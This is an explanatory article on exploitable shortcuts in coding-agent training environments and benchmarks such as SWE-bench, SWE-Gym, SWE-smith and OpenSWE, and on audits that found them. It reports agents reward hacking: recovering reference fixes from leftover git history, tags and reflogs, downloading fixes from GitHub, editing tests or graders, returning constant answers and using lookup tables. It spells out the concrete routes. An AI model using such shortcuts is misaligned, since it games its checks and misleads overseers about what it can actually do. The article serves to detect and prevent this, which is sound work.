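# Exploitable shortcuts replicated across coding and agentic training environments

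## How coding environments are built, graded and copied

A coding agent is a large language model joined to a harness, an ordinary program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the output. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a programming task many times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A grading program gives each rollout a score, called the reward, and a training step then makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring rollouts more likely. An environment consists of the task, the sandbox (a sealed-off computer) where the agent works on it, and the grading program.

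Builders produce coding environments in bulk from a few templates, so a mistake in a template is copied into every environment made from it. Some mistakes create shortcuts that let a model earn the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) traces the problem to the reward, which only partly specifies the objective. Training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward, so it reinforces tricks as readily as real repairs.

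### One bug, from report to reward

In an invented example, a Python library called spanlib reads lengths of time. It returns 3,600 seconds for "1h 30m" because its parser stops at the space. A user reports this as issue 212 on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. A maintainer corrects the file parser.py, adds a test that expects 5,400 seconds, and submits both as a pull request (a proposed set of changes). The project merges the pull request with the note "fixes #212".

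Environment builders search for this pattern. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set out the procedure that later builders started from. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed a test file. A script then split each pull request by file name. For spanlib, the change to parser.py becomes the reference fix, and the change to the test file becomes the hidden tests.

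Next, the builder needs a system that can still run the version of spanlib from that date. This is usually a Docker container, which packages an operating system with the right versions of everything the project depends on. The builder copies the repository (the project's files and their recorded history) into the container and resets the copy to the base commit, the snapshot saved just before the repair.

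The builder then validates the task by running the hidden tests on the broken code, applying the reference fix, and running the tests again. The task is useless unless at least one test goes from failing to passing. Jimenez and colleagues discarded most of their candidates along the way, leaving 2,294 tasks.

The agent receives the text of issue 212 and the repository as it stood before the merge. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out that this is roughly what a maintainer would have had. The agent does not receive the reference fix or the tests. It reads files, runs commands, edits parser.py and stops. The grader then runs the tests that the repair should turn from failing to passing, along with the tests that passed before and should still pass. The reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.

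In training, the model might attempt issue 212 eight times and pass twice. The update makes what the model did in those two rollouts more likely and what it did in the other six less likely. The model learns little from a task that all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, because no attempt scores higher than the others. The useful tasks are those it can solve only some of the time. The update depends only on the score, so it doesn't distinguish between rollouts that scored 1 in different ways.

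### Where the shortcuts come in

Weak tests, meaning tests that accept a wrong solution, come from the pull request itself. The maintainer of spanlib wrote one test, for "1h 30m", to check that the bug she had just fixed did not return. She had no reason to guard against someone trying to pass the test without fixing the bug. A patch that returns 5,400 only for the exact text "1h 30m" will pass her test but still get "2h 15m" wrong. The agent cannot read the test, but it can easily guess the tested example because the bug report quotes it.

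Coding tasks often have a single deciding test. The median SWE-bench task has one test that goes from failing to passing, plus 51 that already passed. Validation doesn't catch wrong fixes that pass this test, because it tries only the broken code and the reference fix. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found such fixes in the training data of an open coding model, including one that skips a step only for the exact path the test checks.

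The second flaw, tests or a grader that the agent can edit, comes from the container and the grading code. Some graders apply the agent's patch to a clean copy of the repository. Others run the tests on the repository as the agent left it, so the agent on issue 212 could change what the existing tests expect. It could also add a configuration file that pytest, the usual Python test runner, loads before the tests, and use it to mark every result as a pass. If the grader writes the reward to a file the agent can edit, the agent could write the 1 itself.

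Accepting only a patch from the agent does not fully prevent tampering with the tests either. In the 2023 procedure, Jimenez and colleagues apply the hidden tests first and the model's patch second, so any changes the patch makes to the test set-up are in effect when the tests run. They count a missing test as a failed one, so deleting tests gains nothing. A stricter grader would discard every change to test files and restore the original tests last, on a machine the agent never touched.

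The third flaw arises when the builder resets the repository to an older commit but leaves the reference fix where the agent can read it. Git, the program that keeps a repository's history, stores every commit as a permanent object, and branches are just names that point at commits. As Gui explains, going back to an older commit, or even deleting a branch, changes which commits Git can reach by name but deletes none of them. In the spanlib container, one command that lists the history of all branches would show a commit with the message "fixes #212", and a second would print the fix. Even if the builder has removed the branch names, the commit stays in Git's database, and the builder has to purge it deliberately because Git's routine clean-up spares recent objects by default.

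The fix can also be outside the history. If the build script installed the newest published spanlib because another package needed it, the repaired parser.py is in the folder of installed packages. If the builder saved the container right after validation, the repaired parser may be among the compiled copies Python keeps of files it has run. Leaving the fix available in the history or in other files is called solution leakage.

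Jimenez and colleagues removed from the issue text every comment written after the pull request's first commit, so that the discussion would not give the solution away. They also copied the repositories with their complete history, branches and tags, so that the base commits would always be available. The history was harmless in their own experiments because the models had no terminal. A search program picked some files to put in the prompt, and the model replied with a patch. The history became a leak once agents with a terminal worked on the same tasks.

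Two other faults resemble exploitable shortcuts but are different problems. The first is tests so strict that they reject a correct repair, which denies the agent a reward it deserved, whereas weak tests reward work it did not do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that experts had already screened. The audit found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138. The second fault is memorization. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or verbatim details of the problem text for at least some tasks, because the model had seen them in training. That spoils the benchmark as a measurement, but the model had this knowledge before the rollout began, so no change to the sandbox can remove it.

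### From one template to thousands of environments

An environment template consists of the parts that many environments share: the build script, the container recipe, the task format and the grading code. The build script reads a table in which each row holds a repository name, a base commit, the two halves of a pull request and a list of tests, and it turns each row into a working environment. It handles every row the same way, whether the row is for Issue 212 or a bug in a plotting library. If the script doesn't purge later commits, they remain in every environment it builds.

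A template spreads the three flaws unevenly. Leftover history and a writable grader come from the script itself, so they should affect nearly all of its output, and a builder can confirm them by checking a few containers. Weak tests vary by task, because the template uses whatever tests came with the pull request and their quality depends on the maintainer who wrote them. Someone has to check task by task to measure how often this produces bad tasks.

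Larger sets of tasks also get less human attention per task. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) did about 200 hours of manual work for the 2,438 tasks in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, or about five minutes each. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) needed about 20 hours for the 50,137 tasks in *SWE-smith*, or about a second and a half each, because all tasks from one repository share a single container image. A stray file in their image for the data-analysis library pandas would be in 2,277 tasks.

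### Three ways for a flaw to recur

When the same flaw shows up in two sets of environments, there are three possible explanations.

The builders of the later set may have run the earlier builders' code or downloaded their container images. In either case, they would have copied the flaw too. Correcting the original helps everyone who rebuilds from it, but the old images still contain the flaw.

Builders who write their own code may still use someone else's task format, which is a list of fields. The SWE-bench format includes the base commit, the reference fix, the hidden tests and the names of the tests that must pass. It specifies which commit the repository should be at when the agent starts, but has no field for what to delete beforehand. Builders who follow it faithfully can therefore reproduce a flaw without sharing any code.

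The environment builders may instead have made the same mistake independently. Cloning a repository and resetting it is the obvious way to get an old version of a project, but Git keeps the later commits after the reset.

Strictly speaking, only the reuse of code or images and the reuse of a format are copying. The distinction matters when the same flaw appears in many sets. If ten sets have it because they were built with one faulty script, it is evidence of only one mistake. If the ten sets were built independently, the mistake was made ten times, which would suggest that sets nobody has inspected, including private ones, have it too.

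### The open families and what they inherited

SWE-bench appeared in October 2023 as an evaluation. Its training split had 19,000 issues and fixes but no sandboxes to run them in, so a model could learn by imitating the fixes but not by writing and testing its own.

SWE-Gym, which Pan and colleagues released in December 2024, supplied the missing sandboxes for 2,438 tasks from 11 other repositories. It is the clearest case of copied code. Pan and colleagues ran SWE-bench's script for extracting tasks, generalised its script for sorting them by version, and used its validation script to check that the reference fix passes more tests than the original code. SWE-Gym therefore inherits SWE-bench's methods for selecting and checking tasks, along with its exposure to weak tests. But Pan and colleagues configured the dependencies themselves and published their own container images, which total 6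 terabytes, so whether later commits survive in an image depends on SWE-Gym's own build step.

*R2E-Gym* followed in April 2025. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) wanted more tasks than human-written issues allow, so they started from commits and had a language model write the bug reports. When a commit had no tests, they generated some with access to the reference fix. This gave 8,135 tasks, 4,578 of them from repositories outside SWE-bench. They borrowed SWE-bench's idea of a test that fails before the fix and passes after it, but their installation scripts, which try combinations of package versions until one works, look like independent work. A leftover commit history in R2E-Gym would therefore be weak evidence of copying.

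SWE-smith, which shares four authors with SWE-bench, came out in the same month and reverses the earlier procedure. It first builds a working environment from the latest version of a project, then uses a language model or automatic edits to insert bugs that make existing tests fail. The correct code is therefore older than the bug. If an environment built this way kept the project's history, the agent would find the answer by looking back one step, and deleting later commits would not remove it.

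*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, May 2025) automated SWE-bench's original approach. It began with about 450,000 pull requests and used a language model to write installation instructions, which worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, intended for reinforcement learning from the start. A sample task has the same fields and field names as SWE-bench, so SWE-rebench copied the format but used a largely new pipeline.

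Badertdinov and colleagues list four changes to the SWE-bench method, all dealing with tasks that agents fail through no fault of their own: unrelated changes mixed into the fix, deleted test files in the test command, names the agent would have to guess, and drifting package versions. These changes are sensible for training, since scoring a correct repair 0 teaches the agent the wrong lesson. They gave less attention to wrong repairs that pass, though they did have a model label how well each task's tests verify the fix. On held-out examples, its labels were right 67% of the time. The prompt for their leaderboard runs also tells the agent, in capitals, not to modify existing tests. This instruction can reduce tampering, but only the container and the grading code can prevent it entirely.

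| Set | Date | Tasks | Repositories | Taken from earlier sets | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2,294 | 12 | (the parent format) | Jimenez and colleagues |
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | 2,438 | 11 | SWE-bench's extraction, versioning and validation scripts | Pan and colleagues |
| R2E-Gym | April 2025 | 8,135 (4,578 without SWE-bench's repositories) | 10 in the smaller set | the fail-then-pass test | Jain and colleagues |
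| SWE-smith | April 2025 | 50,137 | 128 | grading by tests, with the order of construction reversed | Yang and colleagues |
| SWE-rebench | May 2025 | 21,336 | 3,468 | SWE-bench's task fields and part of its method | Badertdinov and colleagues |

The builders of SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith mostly trained their own models by a simpler method than the one in the spanlib example. They collected rollouts, often from a stronger model, kept the ones that passed the tests, and trained a smaller model to imitate them. The tests still determine which rollouts the model learns from, so one that passed by a shortcut goes into the training data with the legitimate ones. The datasets also remain in use. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), which presents a newer and larger collection, fine-tunes models on SWE-Gym and SWE-smith for comparison.

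## The fix left in the repository history: SWE-bench and the benchmarks that copied its format

To keep later commits away from the agent, SWE-bench's builders used a script that disconnected the container's copy of the repository from the original on GitHub. They believed this was enough, but in September 2025, users of the benchmark reported that agents were reading the fix from commits the script had left on disk.

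### Why a reset leaves the fix behind

Git saves a project as a collection of objects, each identified by a hash, a string of characters computed from its contents. As Gui describes, a blob holds the contents of one file, and a tree lists the files and folders inside a folder. A commit points to the tree for the whole project and records the author, a message and the hashes of its parents, the commits just before it. Because commits link only to earlier commits, anyone can trace the history from the base commit for issue 212 in spanlib back to the project's first commit, but can't follow the links forward to the fix.

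An agent looking for the fix therefore needs another starting point, and Git keeps several. A reference is a name attached to a commit. Branches are references that move as developers add commits, while tags normally stay fixed and mark releases. Remote-tracking branches record where the server's branches stood when the local copy last synchronised with it. Git also keeps a reflog, which lists each reference's earlier positions so that people can undo mistakes. GitHub's *Scaling Git's garbage collection* (2022) calls an object reachable if a path leads to it from at least one branch or tag, and unreachable otherwise.

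An example in Git's handbook shows how little a reset removes. It starts with five commits and resets the branch to the third, after which the ordinary log lists only three. But the reflog still has the hash of the fifth, and creating a branch at that hash brings both missing commits back. The example then deletes the new branch and the whole reflog, so no branch or reflog entry points to the lost commits. Even then, `git fsck`, a consistency check, prints the hash of the fifth because it inspects Git's database directly.

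Git's clean-up spares objects less than two weeks old by default, and Git keeps reflog entries for up to 90 days. GitHub says the delay reduces the risk of corrupting a repository on a busy server, where someone may push work that builds on an old object while Git is deleting it. The delay has no such benefit in a container. Every rollout starts from the same saved image, so the later commits never become old enough for Git to delete.

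Epoch AI, a research organisation that repackaged SWE-bench's containers to make them smaller, published the build script for a typical task. The script clones the repository with its full history, resets it to the base commit and removes the remote, which is the link to GitHub. These are the first three steps below, followed by three more that would also have been needed to remove the fix.

| Step | What it takes away | What still leads to the fix |
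|---|---|---|
| `git clone` | nothing | the main branch, remote-tracking branches, later tags |
| `git reset --hard` to the base commit | the local branch's path to later commits | remote-tracking branches, later tags, the reflog |
| `git remote remove origin` | the remote-tracking branches | later tags, the reflog |
| delete the later tags | the last names on later commits | the reflog, `git fsck` |
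| expire the reflog | the record of earlier positions | `git fsck` and other tools that read the database |
| `git gc --prune=now` | the later commits themselves | nothing in the repository |

Epoch AI noticed the gap before anyone had reported an agent using it. It pointed out in a post that a model could check out a later release by its tag or recover dangling commits with `git fsck`. It thought this was unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time but might become one with future models.

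### Issue #465 and the maintainers' reply

The report was issue #465 on SWE-bench's repository. In one of its examples, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet was working on pytest-6202, a task to fix a bug in the pytest test runner. The container held pytest 5.2.4. The agent ran `git log --all`, which lists the commits reachable from any reference, and found the later commit that fixed the bug. It concluded that later versions had already fixed the problem, then applied the same change.

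In a container built by the script above, the remote-tracking branches were gone and the local branch stopped at the base commit, so the agent probably reached the later commits through the tags of later releases. The protection failed because it dealt with only one kind of reference. The agent didn't need the reflog or any specialised knowledge of Git's database.

Members of the SWE-bench team replied publicly that this was an ordinary bug. They had thought their code hid the future history, but it didn't, and they had now patched it. They said the leak had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs, and that only recent models seemed to use it, perhaps because of reward hacking during training.

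The explanation of the bug is consistent with the script. The evidence for the estimate of its effect was much weaker, since the issue discussion described only a quick preliminary search and no automatic way to check existing runs.

In a later check, SWE-bench (2025) compared leaderboard submissions with the reference fixes, ignoring comments and extra files the agent edited. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of a submission's patches contained the reference fix verbatim, and the highest rate was 13%. These figures exclude one submission at 78.7%, which the maintainers traced to an uploading mistake. The results make wholesale copying unlikely, but the check can't measure how often agents read the history. It would miss an agent that read the fix and renamed a variable, and it might well count a match when an agent independently fixed a one-line bug that had one obvious repair.

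The maintainers changed the build so that new images no longer contain future history, and did more cleanup in early 2026. Copies made before the fix still expose that history. Jain notes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the code-editor company Cursor, that the images Cursor had been using predated the fix.

Whether any of this counts as cheating is debatable. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that was working on a regression, a bug in something that used to work, and found the original fix by searching the log once for the issue number. The paper argues that a developer would do the same, so the fault is in shipping the history with the bug. NIST, the US standards institute, listed the SWE-bench discovery among cases of models cheating on evaluations, but it defines cheating by what the evaluator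 intended and takes no position on what the model understood. That definition also suits training, because the reward depends on the tests and not on what the agent thought it was allowed to do.

### Poolside's weekend jump and the other benchmarks

The best-described recurrence comes from Poolside, which develops coding models. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report that their Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, rose by 20% over a weekend during a reinforcement learning run. The new score, about 64%, would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. Its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, so the team suspected a reward hack.

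Adams and colleagues found that the task images contained unpruned history. In a task from the Ansible project, the agent used three commands to search every reference for commits mentioning "ensure_type", pick one whose message described the change it needed, and print that commit in full. Adams and colleagues pruned the images but do not report the model's score afterwards, so it is unclear how much of the jump in score came from the history. When they read more runs, they also found agents looking for fixes on GitHub and elsewhere on the web, which could account for part of it.

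SWE-Bench Pro probably has the leak because its builders repeated the mistake, not because they copied faulty code. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) say in *SWE-Bench Pro* that they built on SWE-bench's best practices, and the tasks follow the same pattern. But Scale Labs says that professional engineers built the containers. The leak also looks different from SWE-bench's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the original set-up does nothing to hide the history beyond resetting the repository. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) adds that tags, reflogs and later branches can survive in the containers. If Scale's engineers had run SWE-bench's script, it would at least have deleted the remote-tracking branches.

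Adams and colleagues found the same flaw in Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, which are also made from real issues in public projects. Both share SWE-bench's format, but each has its own build code. Adams and colleagues do not trace where that code came from, so copying remains possible. SWE-PolyBench's published images are clean, but the code that generates its container recipes is not, so the leak returns for anyone who rebuilds the images or extends the code to new repositories. SWE-bench had the opposite problem after its repair, with sound code but leaking copies.

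SWE-bench Multilingual extends SWE-bench to other programming languages, and the evidence points to code shared between the two. Adams and colleagues report that its containers have no other branches but still contain tags that may expose the solution, which is what SWE-bench's original script would leave. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which compares agent harnesses, describes image-building code that removed future history from Python repositories but only removed the remote from the rest, even though the same program built both. In the non-Python repositories, agents could use a pull request number from the task description to find the commit with the fix.

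*Claw-SWE-Bench* also measures how much the later commits in the history raised scores. It ran eight models on the 300 Multilingual tasks with the same harness, before and after removing those commits. Claude Opus 4.7's score dropped by 8 percentage points (24 tasks), Kimi 2.6's by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2. A 2-point drop is only six tasks and could be chance, but none of the eight models scored higher after the removal. Because the size of the drop varied by model, the leak distorts rankings as well as scores.

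The mistake occurs in private benchmarks too. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes a benchmark modeled on SWE-bench that the company Superconductor built from ten merged pull requests in its own code. Agents could still fetch the finished work from the server. All 339 audited runs used Git in some way, and 49 of them retrieved the real solution. In 32 of those, the agent reused the solution directly.

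Repairs have spread slowly. Someone reported the history leak in SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, and Poolside ran into it again in 2026. Poolside and CAIS also had to patch Harbor, a program that runs many benchmarks through one interface, because its converted versions of the tasks still had the leak. CAIS published its own corrected copy and warned that the official Harbor images might remain vulnerable. In October 2026, *Arctic-SWE*, a paper on training coding agents, described SWE-Bench Pro's images as still containing the fix in their repository history and SWE-bench Verified's as clean.

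### What a full cleanup removes and what it keeps

The builder can clean the history either by cutting it off at the base commit or by replacing it with a new repository without any earlier commits.

To remove the fix from the repository history, *Arctic-SWE* deletes every reference, expires the reflog, and finally prunes the unreachable objects. Pruning has to come last because Git keeps any object that a tag, a remote-tracking branch or a reflog entry still leads to. Git may also have packed many references into a single file, so deleting reference files one by one isn't enough. *Arctic-SWE* uses a Git command that removes both packed and unpacked references. Rajendhran's cleanup also deletes the temporary pointers that Git leaves after operations such as a reset or a fetch.

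The base commit and everything before it should stay. Developers use old commits to find out why a line of code exists, and Epoch AI argues that a model should be able to do so as well. The grader may also need the base commit. In *Arctic-SWE*, the grader computes the agent's patch by comparing the final files with that commit, so the cleanup leaves the container pointing at it.

Deleting tags takes more care than deleting branches. Some Python projects, including pytest, compute their version number from the most recent tag when someone installs them. Without any tags, the installation can fail or produce a version number that other packages reject. SWE-bench's script installs the project after it cleans up the history, so deleting all the tags during the cleanup could break working tasks. A builder can avoid this by deleting the later tags and keeping those on the base commit and its ancestors,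 which don't expose later commits. *Arctic-SWE* and Rajendhran remove the old tags too, which works as long as nothing recomputes the version afterwards.

Starting a new repository with a single commit is simpler and leaves less to get wrong. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* does this, as do CAIS and Cursor. The agent loses the legitimate history along with the fix, so the task becomes less like real maintenance work. CAIS and Cursor restore the original history at scoring time for the tests. Until then, CAIS keeps it in the container, in a hidden folder with an unremarkable name. An agent with permission to read that folder could find it by searching the whole disk. Keeping the history outside the container until the agent has finished would prevent this.

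Any cleanup method needs a check. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), a study of a search tool for coding agents, inspects Git's database after each cleanup and cancels the run if any later commit remains. This check stopped 12 runs that would otherwise have gone ahead with the fix still on disk.

Even a perfect cleanup can miss an answer older than the base commit. If the bug is a regression, an earlier commit may already contain the answer, because the code once worked. *Code Isn't Memory* found five further runs in which the agent opened a past commit that touched the files the reference fix changes. Removing those commits would change the task, so the study discarded the runs.

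### Why a leak in a benchmark matters for training

This leak makes evaluation scores misleading. Training sets are often built the same way, and there the leak can also change how the model works. *One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines its reinforcement learning tasks in the SWE-bench format. The agent starts from checkout(*R*, *b*), the repository *R* at its base revision *b*.

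The agent is supposed to see only the repository as it was at *b*, but a real container also includes whatever else came with the clone. Zhao and colleagues add separate controls against reward hacking. Other training sets, including SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, have shipped with leaks. *Arctic-SWE* reports that its own training images came as full clones, with the main branch typically thousands of commits ahead of the base commit. Running `git log --all` was enough to find the fix, even with the network off.

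The leak affects training most on tasks that are too hard for the model. Suppose issue 212 were so hard that all eight rollouts would fail without the leak, which would normally make it useless for training. If two of the eight read the fix in the history and pass, the task looks useful, but the only successes to reinforce are those two.

*Arctic-SWE* describes searching the repository history as a learned habit. Poolside's jump fits this, since it appeared partway through a reinforcement learning run. But Adams and colleagues do not say whether the environments in that run leaked their fixes as SWE-Bench Pro did, so the model may have been rewarded for reading fixes, or it may just have become better at exploring a repository.

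## An audit of 147 training environments: Avalon-M1

General Reasoning, a company that builds tools for reinforcement learning, looked for such leaks in its training environments. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model, in 147 environments. An appendix lists the faults the company found in them and how it fixed them.

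General Reasoning built most of the 147 environments, for work such as trading, scientific research and rewriting well-known programs in another language. The others are public and include SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench V2. Zarov and colleagues found problems with nearly all of the public ones. Some rewarded shortcuts, some had incomplete instructions, and some lacked a reference solution.

The model usually works as a team of copies. One copy acts as the CEO and can hire up to eight more, and they all share files and a message board. Every copy receives the same reward for the group's result, so if one copy working on issue 212 found the fix and posted it for the others, the training step would reinforce what all of them had done.

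### Checking rollouts while the model trained

Zarov and colleagues audited the environments before training began, then again every one to three days during training. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, where a session is one run of an environment. From each session they extracted the result of every tool call, every error and the reason the session ended.

Some of their checks look for malfunctions, such as a session that ends twice, a reward that isn't a finite number, or an environment where many sessions crash. These faults distort training too. If an environment breaks and reports a score of 0, the training step treats whatever the agent did as a failure.

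Signature searches scan the agents' commands and the environment's replies for known signs of a shortcut. These include a Git command that reaches past the base commit, a download from a code-hosting site, an attempt to read the grader's files, and feedback that resembles the reference answer. In the spanlib container, such a search would flag the command that lists the history of all branches.

A signature search finds only what someone has thought to search for, so the auditors also examined the scores. When many sessions in an environment end on exactly the same score, the agents have usually found one fixed answer that earns reward regardless of the question. For the three best sessions in each environment, the auditors also rebuilt the finished work from the log of the agent's edits and checked what it did. This can catch cheating that leaves no suspicious command. In one environment,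 the agents had to write a database server in Rust, and one team's Rust program just started a server written in Python.

The auditors confirmed every finding in the raw logs before changing anything. They first found many types of fault in rollouts rather than in code review, which is a good reason to keep auditing throughout a run, because an improved model may try approaches that its earlier versions never did.

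### What the totals count

Over the run, General Reasoning merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, not counting changes to its platform and harness. Many of these fixes were unrelated to shortcuts. For example, 49 repositories needed repairs for faults that killed sessions, and 34 for wrong grading or broken tasks. The table below covers only the faults that let an agent earn undeserved reward.

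| Fault | What it covers | Repositories fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference leakage | replies to the agent that include the reference answer, the marking criteria or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| Constant answers | one fixed answer that earns much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | a program that the agent should write from scratch but that passes the work to existing software | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | answers in files, repository history or online sources, and graders that rely on files the agent can change | 14 |
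| Reward design | rewards that grow with the number of tool calls, or that pay as much for passive play as for active play | 11 |
| Lookup tables | a program with stored outputs for the known test inputs | 2 |

A repository can appear in several rows, so adding them up would count some repositories twice.

Reference leakage and recoverable solutions differ in how the answer reaches the agent. In reference leakage, the environment includes the answer in text it returns. Most of these leaks came from attempts to be helpful or were by-products of the software: feedback on a submission, extra data attached to a tool result, or an error message that lets the agent try again. If the spanlib grader replied "expected 5400, got 3600" to a failed submission, the agent could write 5400 straight into the parser. A recoverable solution is one the agent has to search for, such as a later commit in Git.

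Neither number measures how common the history leak is in coding environments. Only 48 of the 147 environments belong to the software sector, so some of the 60 must come from other fields. The 14 include graders that trust files the agent can edit, which is a tampering problem, not a leak. The totals better support the conclusion that builders, including professional ones, overlook such faults across many kinds of task.

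### Four public families

In the SWE-smith environments that General Reasoning audited, the last commit contained the working code, and the bug was an uncommitted change. Running `git diff`, which prints the differences between the project's files and the last commit, therefore showed the bug, and one more command restored the working code.

This follows from how Yang and colleagues construct tasks. They store each bug as a set of edits that breaks working code, and the solution is to reverse those edits. Tasks from the same repository share a container image, so a program has to apply the right edits before the agent starts. If it doesn't commit them, the solution is equally easy to find for every bug.

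The original SWE-smith may not have this flaw. Yang and colleagues describe saving each broken version as a branch in a copy of the repository, so whoever adapted the tasks for the audited version may have introduced the uncommitted change. Committing the bug would hide it from a plain `git diff` but leave the working code one commit back, so both versions need a new repository whose first commit contains the broken code. Better tests can't catch this shortcut, because an agent that restores the original file has a correct solution.

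SWE-Gym had the more familiar leak. The containers in the audited version still included later commits, so a model could find the upstream fix with `git log --all`. Any full clone has this flaw, regardless of the bug or project.

The agents Pan and colleagues used to collect training examples already had a terminal, so the 491 successful rollouts they trained their model on could include some fixes copied from the repository's history. But those rollouts came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and SWE-bench's maintainers had seen only more recent models use the history.

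OpenSWE had the same leak on a larger scale. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report building OpenSWE's 45,320 environments from about 12,800 repositories. Cloning each project inside its container ran into network failures and GitHub's rate limits, so they kept a local store of bare repositories, which contain Git's database without the usual working files. For each task, they checked out the right commit and copied the code into the image. Every environment gets its code through this step, and if the copy included Git's database, it also included the fix.

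Fu and colleagues did look for some shortcuts. They used language models to write the container recipes and grading scripts, and when a script passed validation, another model checked that it hadn't hard-coded the result. This guards against cheating by the models that build the environments, but the agent that later works on the task can take other shortcuts, such as using the repository history.

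The two history leaks probably arose separately, because Pan and colleagues configured SWE-Gym's containers largely by hand, while OpenSWE has its own automated pipeline. However, Zarov and colleagues describe both sets as full clones, which doesn't quite match Fu and colleagues' account of copying from a local store. General Reasoning may have loaded both sets with its own cloning script, in which case it caused both leaks with a single mistake. Inspecting the original images would settle whether the leaks arose separately.

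SWE-rebench V2 leaked information through its feedback. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) presents 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. Test programs report their results in different layouts, so a parser converts each task's output into a list of test names marked as passed, failed or in error. In the audited version, the agent received the whole list after every failed submission.

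The grader needs those names to decide the reward, but the agent shouldn't see them. In the spanlib task, a failed test called `test_space_between_hours_and_minutes` would show the agent exactly where to look. The leak reveals less than the reference fix does, and it helps only an agent that can submit again. Zarov and colleagues found that some environments graded repeat submissions, and 48 adopted a software update to prevent this. The appendix doesn't say whether SWE-rebench V2 was one of them. This flaw also doesn't depend on the task, because the code that writes the reply prints whatever names the parser gives it. General Reasoning changed the feedback in its environments to report only correctness, scores and counts.

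A fault in shared code may expose the answers to only some tasks. In Xiaomi's MiMo coding tasks, which the audit also covered, only about a fifth had the implementation on a leftover branch. To fix the history leaks, Zarov and colleagues now rebuild each repository so that no commit, reference or reflog entry leads to anything after the task's starting commit.

A similar repair can go in the task format. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* adds a field to the SWE-bench format for commands that run as soon as a container starts and remove information about future commits. The published image still contains the fix until those commands run, so a training program that ignores the field would bring the leak back. Cleaning the image when it is built protects everyone who uses it.

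### From the repository to the network

After General Reasoning cleaned the history, one audit covered 66 OpenSWE sessions. In 24 of them, the agents downloaded the repository or the pull request's changes from GitHub. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42.

If each session scored either 0 or 1, these averages would correspond to 14 successes in the 24 sessions that downloaded the code and 2 in the 42 that didn't. The average over all 66 would be 0.24, about five times the average without the downloads. Anyone who saw only that overall average would greatly overestimate how well the model could fix bugs.

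The comparison can't show exactly how much the downloads raised the score, because the agents chose when to download code, and those that did may have been working on different tasks from those that didn't. The 66 sessions may also come from only a few tasks, since the training run makes 16 attempts at each. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain if the downloaded code made no difference.

Zarov and colleagues describe this as displacement, meaning that closing one route pushed the agents towards another. They don't report how many OpenSWE sessions used the network before the clean-up, so the agents may have been downloading fixes all along. Either way, cleaning the repository didn't stop copied fixes from earning reward. SWE-rebench V2 had the same problem, with network downloads accounting for 11 of the 19 full rewards in the audit.

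The training run's sampling method could have made this worse. The run sampled an environment more often when the environment's average reward was changing quickly, which normally indicates that the model is learning. But the average also rises when the model exploits a shortcut in more rollouts, so the run could give extra training time to an environment where the use of a shortcut was spreading.

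Zarov and colleagues conclude that a repair should secure a property instead of blocking a symptom. In the spanlib example, the symptom is an agent that runs `git log --all`. If the builder blocked only that command, the agent could still get the repaired code from the reflog, the pull request on GitHub or the latest published release of spanlib. The builder wants the agent to have no way to obtain that code. Rebuilding the repository secures this inside the container, but the network needs its own controls.

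The simplest control is to turn the network off. General Reasoning couldn't always do this, because some environments download repositories and dependencies during set-up and some tasks require packages or pre-trained models. For ordinary bug fixing, though, turning it off may be enough. Badertdinov and colleagues designed their images to include all the dependencies, so tests can run without downloads. With similar images, a builder could finish the set-up and disconnect the container before the agent starts.

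Blocking whole websites is too crude when the agent needs the network, because one site may host both a required package and the fix. General Reasoning instead sends the traffic through a proxy, a separate program that checks each request against an ordered list of rules. A rule can depend on the site, the path within it and the type of request, and the proxy refuses anything that no rule allows. The rules can be looser during set-up, but the environment switches to stricter ones before the agent's first command, and the proxy closes every connection that began under the old rules.

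The rules have to fit the task because a package registry can also supply the fix. The public server for Go packages can serve any later commit of a project as if it were a release, so an agent that can't reach GitHub could still get the fix there, either from the project or from a fork (someone else's copy of it). General Reasoning's rules block the project and its forks first and only then allow the rest of the server. For spanlib, the equivalent would be to allow Python packages in general but block spanlib itself.

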